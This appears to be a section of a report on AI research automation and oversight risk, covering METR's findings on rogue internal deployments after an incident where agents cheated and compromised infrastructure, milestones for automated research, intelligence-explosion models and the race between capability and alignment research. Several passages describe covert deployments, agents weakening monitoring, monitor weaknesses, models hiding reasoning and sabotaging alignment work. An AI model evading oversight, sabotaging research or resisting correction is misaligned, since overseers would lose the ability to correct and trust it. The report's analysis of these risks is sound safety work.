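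An AI system might escape human control without leaving its developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Agents hidden inside an AI company would not need to obtain their own chips and electricity, as escaped copies would, because the company pays for them. But the company could stop them more easily if it found them, so they would depend much more on staying undetected.

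Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, predicted in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity, that leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert and persistent deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness had moved, not estimating the probability of a takeover.

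Conclusions about propensity call for more caution, because the agents were running with reduced safeguards and many of them faced impossible tasks. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Cotra herself notes that the agents made little effort to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

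Her forecast covers only the first step towards a takeover. In the later steps she describes, the hidden agents recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring, while the company gives them more and more of the work of developing AI.

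## Automated AI research: how the milestone is defined and measured

Human control depends partly on people keeping pace with AI systems, which would become much harder if AI took over AI development. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI* that AI systems are already an integral part of research at leading companies, and that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is coming.

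"Full automation" could mean that AI can make a little progress with no people at all, that it contributes more than people do, or that people have become a hindrance. These points could be years apart. Ajeya Cotra warns on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

AI research here means everything a developer's technical staff do, including choosing what to try, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results.

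### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra defines three levels of automation by what would happen to a field's output if its people, or its machines, suddenly vanished:

- **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress alone, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would raise output.

Machines have reached supremacy in chess, because a human partner adds nothing to a modern chess program and costs money. They haven't even reached adequacy in farming. Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% without machines and by 100% without people, because nobody would operate the tractors.

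Those two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. The same can happen at an AI company. Suppose its researchers and AI agents together make 100 units of progress a year. The researchers would make 55 units without the agents, and the agents would make 5 without the researchers. The company has passed adequacy, because the agents would make some progress without the researchers. It has not reached parity, because losing the researchers would reduce its progress by 95%, while losing the agents would reduce it by only 45%.

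The losses total 140%. Of the 100 units, 40 exist only because researchers and agents work together (100 − 55 − 5). Those 40 units disappear whichever group leaves, so adding the two losses counts them twice. The total can be less than 100% if each group alone would do mostly the same work as the other. For example, if each could make 80 units alone, losing either group would reduce output by only 20%.

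The table continues the invented example, with the company's actual progress set to 100 at every stage.

| Stage | Agents alone | Researchers alone | Loss without researchers | Loss without agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 | 100% | 30% |
| Adequacy | 5 | 55 | 95% | 45% |
| Parity | 40 | 30 | 60% | 70% |
| Full automation (Cotra) | 80 | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 | None (a gain of 5%) | 95% |

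The "full automation" row uses a definition Cotra gave in an earlier set of predictions. The leading AI company meets it if firing all of its technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She calls the number "pretty arbitrary" and places the milestone somewhat beyond parity. People could still matter a good deal at that point, since the company in the table would lose a fifth of its progress without them.

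None of these definitions specifies how long the people would be gone, which could change how much progress would be lost. Agents with a queue of planned experiments might lose very little in the first week. Cotra thought the agents available when she wrote would probably get "catastrophically stuck" and that progress would stop within weeks, so the loss over a year would be close to 100%.

She was not certain of this, because tens of thousands of agents might write enormous amounts of bad code and still advance the field a bit over several years. She would not have been shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. Probably nobody would notice, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

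### The automated coder and the levels above it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a series of milestones that begins with the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The automated coder milestone is close to Cotra's parity, but only for software engineering. A company could reach it while its agents were still poor at deciding which experiments to run, so it may arrive well before parity in AI research as a whole.

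The definition also depends on what a company would choose, so wages could affect the answer. Suppose losing the engineers would slow a company's software work by 50%, and losing the AI would slow it by 45%. The AI falls just short of parity if judged by output alone. But the company might prefer to lay off the engineers if they cost far more than the AI.

The group's first milestone was previously the superhuman coder. According to the discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, this system has to outperform research engineers at every pure engineering task. An AI with one minor weakness would fail that test, even if its employer would choose to keep it over the engineers. Neither milestone requires "research taste", the skill of picking promising experiments, although two of the forecasters in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* expected the first superhuman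 coder to have at least as much of it as the median researcher at a leading company.

Top-expert-dominating AI is a much higher milestone. Kokotajlo defines it as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This covers far more than AI research, so a system could run an AI company's entire research programme and still miss the milestone because it fell short of the best trial lawyers. Matching the best experts in AI research does not automatically amount to supremacy in that field, but cheap and fast copies of such a system would probably leave human researchers with little to add.

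### What the companies report

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

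Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Anthropic's own models therefore gathered and graded the evidence, and if they tend to miss the corrections people make, 26% is too high. The rise since February would be more reliable than the 26% figure, provided the models made the same errors in both months.

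Even if the rise really was that large, Claude may have improved less than it suggests. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when people stop directing the work closely and start supervising it. If many tasks were just below that boundary in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them to AL4 at once.

The index also can't show whether Anthropic has reached adequacy. Someone still supervises every task at AL4, so Claude could lead 100% of the work, yet the research might stop without occasional corrections from supervisors that no agent could make.

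OpenAI uses a job title for its milestone, "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built such a system. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

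That figure leaves out failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks and needed help with 55% of those successes, they would have completed about 32% of all tasks alone (0.7 × 0.45). Human interns need help too, so the title of intern may be fair. But an intern's work is not evidence of adequacy if others have to choose the tasks and step in when they go wrong.

These disclosures are still more informative than earlier ones. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had by then reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's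 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### A test with unpublished research questions

Most outside tests of AI research give agents a score to improve or a known result to reproduce. On CORE-Bench, agents receive the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But researchers also have to decide which questions are worth pursuing and recognise when an approach has failed, and a fixed score does not measure those skills well.

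In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that no longer resemble its training data.

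For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded its work as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they could not overcome was a bug in the software that connected them to the model, and the researchers patched it. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

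The research was poor. The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses much like those of the original authors, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

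Agents like these seem much closer to being automated coders than to giving a company parity in AI research. The results are less informative about adequacy, because a rejected paper can still contain some progress, and the reviewers found a few minor results interesting.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released more capable models, so the results may already understate what agents can do.

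A larger uncertainty is how much AI development depends on this kind of open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies instead consists of improving performance on well-specified targets, where agents have already beaten human experts in several tests. If most of the work is of that kind, a company could get a long way towards full automation with agents that could not write an acceptable conference paper.

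### Code written, work led and speed of progress

The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast its research is moving. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but people still have to review that code, and review has become the new bottleneck.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.37 times faster. Instant coding would raise that to 1.43.

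The limit still applies when AI helps with nearly everything. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* gives the example of research in which AI helps little with 1% of the workload, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. It adds that an AI could partly compensate by choosing experiments very well, since it would then need to run fewer of them.

The share of work that AI leads is different again, because it depends on who directs a task. Claude could lead a task that takes as long as it always did, while a researcher who directs Claude closely might finish another in a tenth of the usual time. The index figures are better evidence that Anthropic's staff have changed how they work than that AI can speed up the development of future models, though Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called them "the clearest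 indication yet" that it can.

METR tried to measure the speed of progress directly by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff over 11 weeks, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty.

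In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model gave much higher estimates for their own work, saying it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of one of the losses in Cotra's definitions. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the rate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.18, a loss of 38%. The ends of METR's wider range (1.3 and 3) give losses of 18% and 53%. The true loss is probably somewhat higher, because AI was already helping before October 2025.

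Anthropic would be at parity only if losing all its researchers set it back less than losing the AI, which seems unlikely at present. Staff told METR that AI contributes to research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Research can therefore move about twice as fast while people remain essential to it.

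The doubling is uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed somewhat among themselves and limited the claim to "well specified tasks". The index relies on work that is easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

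### What outsiders can observe

The automated coder is probably the easiest of these definitions to observe from outside a company. A company that valued AI above its entire engineering staff would have good reason to stop hiring engineers, and outsiders can track job advertisements and staff numbers. This signal would still be unreliable, because a company might stop hiring when it was short of money, or keep its engineers to check the AI's work even if it could do without them.

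Supremacy might eventually become obvious if a company dismissed its researchers and pulled ahead of its rivals, but this warning would come very late. Adequacy and parity give no comparable visible sign, because a company can reach either milestone without changing whom it employs.

Outsiders can also follow the benchmark scores of released models. These give some idea of how fast AI is improving but not why, and they leave out the better models that companies have in-house. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. He also quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic seems to have already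 crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

Company reports do not reliably show how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions by raising the reasonable concern that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

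Standard categories would at least make companies easier to compare. Epoch AI has proposed a shared list of the tasks involved in AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Companies could use the list to report where AI helps their internal work and where it doesn't, in categories such as writing experiment code or deciding what to run next, but it wouldn't make them report more honestly.

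Evaluators working inside a company could run tests closer to Cotra's definitions. They could measure how much research output falls on a day when the company's models are offline, and in a week when most of the staff are on holiday. Both tests would probably understate the effect of removing the AI or the people, because each can continue for a while with work already under way. A longer trial could give agents several real projects for three months, with no help from staff, and compare the results with those of ordinary teams.

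## How automated research could outrun human oversight

People can oversee automated research only if they can follow what the AI agents are doing and correct problems before the agents move on. They could lose that ability if the agents produce far more work than people can check, or if the agents improve AI so fast that a much more capable generation of systems replaces the current one before people have finished studying it.

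Neither would amount to loss of control on its own, because the agents might be doing what their developers want. But if something went wrong, people might not find out, or might find out too late to fix it.

### More work than people can read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how far human readers would fall behind. He imagines 10,000 AI researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Over a full day they would produce about a trillion tokens:

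10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10¹²

He compares them with 1,000 people who do nothing but read. At 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, the group gets through 600 million words a week, or roughly 10⁸ a day. The agents therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read.

Lermen expects the gap to widen. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and four more years at that rate would multiply the agents' output by more than 100. If the number of readers stayed the same, the ratio would be around a million by September 2030.

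The assumed speed is probably too high for most systems. It comes from a figure reported for one model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In an earlier analysis, the research group Forethought assumed only about ten words a second for each copy of a leading model. At that speed, 10,000 agents would write only 100 times as much as the people could read.

The daily total is easier to believe, because *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, ten times Lermen's total. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They signed it in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη*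 (2026).

Overseers could read a random sample of the output instead of all of it. The head of a human laboratory doesn't read every line her staff write, and most of a trillion tokens would be failed code and discarded drafts.

Suppose some agents are quietly weakening the safety tests for the next model, and signs of this appear in 50,000 passages a day. Readers who see one passage in 10,000 have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of these on a given day. If the signs appear in only 500 passages a day, the daily chance falls to 5%, and the chance over a month is 78%. At Lermen's ratio for 2030, the daily chance would be only 5% even with 50,000 such passages a day. Readers would also have to recognise the problem.

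Random reading can therefore catch a common problem, or a rare one that lasts long enough. For anything rare and urgent, people would need other AI systems to choose what they read or to summarise it. Google DeepMind has proposed a hierarchy of this kind, in which cheap monitors pass uncertain cases up to more capable ones. People would then depend on the monitors, and Lermen gives several reasons to doubt that they could:

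- Many monitors work by reading a model's written reasoning, but models don't always write down the reasoning that produced their answer. An automated researcher trying to make AI more efficient might also adopt designs that reason in numbers instead of words.
- People stop double-checking an automated process after its first few results turn out to be correct. Researchers have documented this habit in many other kinds of automation.
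- An alarm tells people that something is wrong without telling them how to fix it.
- A trustworthy AI overseer is itself something alignment research has yet to produce, and Lermen expects automation to help capability research more.

Overseers already depend on AI to some extent. InfoCom reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident needed AI to analyse what the agents had done. Dawn Song, one of Chan's co-authors and a vice-president of AI research at Meta, argues that people can no longer monitor agents adequately without AI.

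The same incident also gives some grounds for optimism. With AI's help, a handful of investigators reconstructed much of what about 1,200 agents had done and published their findings roughly six weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI's failure to run its monitors on those tests is also much easier to fix than a volume of work too large for people to read.

### Losing the skill to fix problems

Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and fix problems. Misaligned systems could then "poison" the development of their successors, for example by passing on hidden aims.

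A researcher who writes training code herself may notice an odd result and investigate it, but if she only approves a finished summary, she never sees it. A new employee who has never had to repair a failed training run may not know where to start when the AI agents cannot be trusted to do it.

Chan and colleagues present this as a possibility but do not measure it. The lost opportunities seem easier to restore than the lost expertise, since a company can reassign staff in a week but may need years to train them. If automation happened very quickly, though, experienced researchers would have little time to forget what they knew. Their knowledge would more likely be out of date, because the newest systems would work in ways no one had learned.

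Competition makes it harder to keep people involved. Human review is already the bottleneck for AI-written code at Anthropic, so a company that cut back on review could move faster than its rivals, but it would often lose the time in which somebody could have spotted a mistake. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a professor who predicted that once AI could run complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people by any means.

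### How AI progress could speed itself up

Human researchers don't become faster or more numerous every time they publish a good idea. Automated researchers might, because a better algorithm can improve them or let the same chips run more of them. Lermen captures this with a simple equation:

dC/dt = kC

In the equation, C is the AI's ability to do AI research and k is a constant. C grows in proportion to its current level, so its growth is exponential. If k is 0.2 a month, for example, C doubles about every 3.5 months.

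AI progress is already roughly exponential. Lermen calculates that effective compute, which combines the growth in chips with the growth in algorithmic efficiency, doubles about every 3.7 months. If k is constant, the doubling time is too, so the equation predicts a break from past progress only if automation increases k. Lermen also notes that his model assumes AI can overcome bottlenecks such as slow experiments and ideas that become harder to find.

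Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a fuller model of whether AI progress would keep accelerating after AI had taken over all AI research, even if nobody added any chips. They call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion. Each software improvement expands the automated workforce but also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

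Their toy example begins with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The next doubling allows four, and so on. The pace of later doublings depends on how many papers each one requires. In the table, that number triples with each doubling in the "fizzle" scenario and rises by only half in the "explosion" scenario.

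| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. At the tipping point, each step requires exactly twice as much work as the last, but the workforce also doubles, so every step takes two months. In the explosion, the steps shorten so quickly that an infinite number would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop progress before then, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

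Eth and Davidson summarise the race with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In their model each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

Researchers estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. They suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings then take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days if r is 3, or 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if r is 0.7.

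People would struggle to keep up even in the slower case. Suppose a safety team needs six months to understand a newly discovered flaw. If the software's doubling time held steady at six months, the software would have improved twofold by the time the team finished. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, it would have improved about 13-fold, even though progress was slowing throughout, and the team would be studying a badly outdated system. A software intelligence explosion would therefore be enough for research to outrun oversight, but it probably isn't necessary.

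Better AI would also help the team, although some of the team's work might be hard to speed up. Chan and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one dose at a time. Human oversight has the same disadvantage when it relies on meetings, approvals and people learning how a new system works.

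### What r might be

Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates that Epoch AI had made for several kinds of software:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for solving planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
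| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

They considered image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its range was wide, from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements the estimates left out, such as better tools and wholly new abilities, they put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which automated researchers in their scenario would lack. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last if r were 0.5, and about 70% as long if it were 2.

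Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. From the average of the central values, they calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation. This assumes that r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears.

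These estimates could be too high, because chips and research effort grew together in the past and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), also work well only at large scale, which would push the estimates up too. The estimates could instead be too low, because most of them ignore gains made after a model's main training run. They also count researchers without allowing for ability, even though one brilliant scientist may have an idea that a million mediocre ones never would.

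The measure of research effort is also crude. The newer estimates count the people who have published papers in each area, and the estimated r changes if neighbouring fields that also contributed were growing at a different rate. The historical evidence seems to favour r above 1, but it does not establish that r would stay above 1 once AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

### What could slow the loop

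Lermen cites the philosopher David Thorstad among those who argue that bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, steady progress has required many more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out. The estimates of r already account for this, at least for the past, so the more serious doubts concern what extra researchers cannot supply.

The most important bottleneck is probably computing power for experiments. A million automated researchers would be of limited use if they spent most of their time waiting for chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips could run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing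 power.

Whether this reply works depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues. Better algorithms alone would not remove the bottleneck, because they make the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion as the experiments. If small experiments remain informative, the bottleneck is much weaker. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

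Training time could also slow progress. The largest runs can last three months or more, and each new generation would take at least that long if it had to be trained from scratch. But developers can improve an existing model without retraining it, or use efficiency gains to shorten their runs. In an example from Forethought, a developer whose algorithms become 30 times as efficient could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left over for a larger model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

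In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself without extra people or chips. They calculate that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of capabilities to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual rise since coding agents appeared is 9%.

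By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs for self-sustaining acceleration. The doubling in speed that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with this, because AI can speed up research a lot without each speedup leading to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their data and model are both very uncertain. They also report that the effect has been getting stronger, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

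In their model, full automation would not guarantee an explosion. AI may be much better at some parts of the work than others, which could produce a burst of growth that soon ends. Amdahl's law also limits the gains. If AI can improve only one of two training steps that each use half the computing power, training can never become more than twice as efficient. AI could also become superb at optimising algorithms while improving much more slowly at other things. That would be less dangerous, since loss of control would probably require broader abilities.

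Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes other feedback loops that could strengthen the effect, in which AI designs better chips and helps produce more of them. These would take longer to have an effect because building factories takes years.

AI companies hold most of the data that could settle these arguments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much the companies spend on running AI agents for research, rather than on experiments or salaries. Without them, outsiders may not know that the loop has become self-sustaining until progress has accelerated.

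### Where AI researchers disagree

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen of the 25 raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

The interviewees disagreed about how likely this was. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because experts can rarely recognise such ideas in advance. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The agents that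 Kirgis and colleagues later tested were also weaker at coming up with ideas than at carrying them out.

Researchers at AI companies may know more than academics, because they see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail. They may also be biased, because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics have incentives too, since some worry that talking about an intelligence explosion would make them look like cranks.

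The interviewees also differed on whether outsiders would get to see the most capable systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected models that could do AI research to be kept for internal use, and a fifth expected them to be released publicly. Those who predicted secrecy pointed out that a company would not want to speed up its competitors' research, while those who predicted release thought companies would need the revenue.

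Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through personal recommendations and professional contacts, so these proportions should not be taken as typical of the field. The interviews also predate most of the progress in automated research that companies have reported, so some of the sceptics may have since changed their minds.

Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, but they were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a limit would come too early and block useful work. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it tracks the intelligence explosion people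 worry about.

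## Whether capability research will be automated before alignment research

Automated research would be less dangerous if AI sped up alignment research at least as much as capability research. Developers could then understand each generation of systems before building the next. If capability research speeds up first, they may end up with far more capable systems without knowing much more about how to make them do what people intend.

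*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares two scenarios. In one, AI makes capability research ten times as fast in 2030, but alignment research gets no comparable boost until 2032. In the other, the order is reversed. By 2032, the field that sped up first would have made 20 years of progress at today's pace, and the other field two. At that speed, even a two-month lag would leave alignment research a year and a half behind.

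The order would matter much less if today's alignment methods worked on far more capable systems. But if those methods failed, developers might not get a second attempt. Lermen points out that developers can currently respond to a failure by reverting to an earlier model, retraining or pausing, and that a strongly superhuman system might be able to prevent all three.

### Why capability research may come first

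An automated researcher needs to know whether its last idea worked, and in capability research it can often find out within hours, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Lermen's example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that come with automatic tests. The best publicly reported model solved about 20% of them when the benchmark appeared in 2024, and several models passed 85% by early 2026. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a system would decline to seize power if it had a real chance.

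Developers can also train models on results like these by rewarding answers that pass the tests, which makes the models better at the sort of work that capability research involves. Rewarding a model for appearing honest is riskier, because a model that can recognise a test may learn to be honest only when it is being tested.

Lermen probably overstates how trustworthy capability scores are. He writes that models cannot fake high performance, but OpenAI had already announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of coding ability, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Still, developers usually find out when they have overestimated a model's capability, because a coding product that doesn't work loses customers, and they can then try again. They would get no such warning from a misaligned system that behaves well until it can resist correction.

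Some questions in alignment research are also hard to settle by experiment. Lermen asks what it means for a system to be aligned, and how it should behave when it gets conflicting instructions from two people it answers to. An agent could write a thousand essays on either question, and no one could say which was best.

Companies also have a stronger commercial incentive to automate capability research. They already assign most of their human researchers to capabilities, and they may divide their automated researchers the same way. A small share for alignment might be enough, since 5% of a million automated researchers would be 50,000. But the other 950,000 would be building systems that may be harder to align.

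Commercial pressure favours some alignment work. Customers dislike a chatbot that invents facts or an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page, so companies have good reason to fix these faults, but less reason to look for faults that customers never see.

Misaligned AI systems might sabotage alignment research in particular. A system with secretly misaligned aims would have a reason to do this work badly, since good work might expose those aims or change them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that such a system could slip errors into its research or hold back its best ideas. Capability research would threaten the system less, though a more capable successor with different aims might still replace it.

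Alignment research could also lag behind even if every automated researcher were loyal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that some of the work has to be done in sequence, so adding workers does not shorten it. In his toy model, alignment requires 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

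If the dangerous systems are 26 years away, anything that brings them two years closer would leave the long projects unfinished, even if it also completed all 900 years of the divisible work. Soares thinks that observing how models behave is fairly easy to divide among many people, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds isn't, and may have to wait for researchers who have grown up with an earlier, flawed set.

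Soares made this argument against people who justify capability work by its benefits for alignment, so his toy model assumes human researchers. AI systems might think much faster than people. At 15 times human speed, a 25-year project would take 20 months. Running more copies still would not shorten it. Faster thinking would speed up capability research too, but capability researchers may spend more of their time waiting for chips.

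### A forecast for ten areas of research

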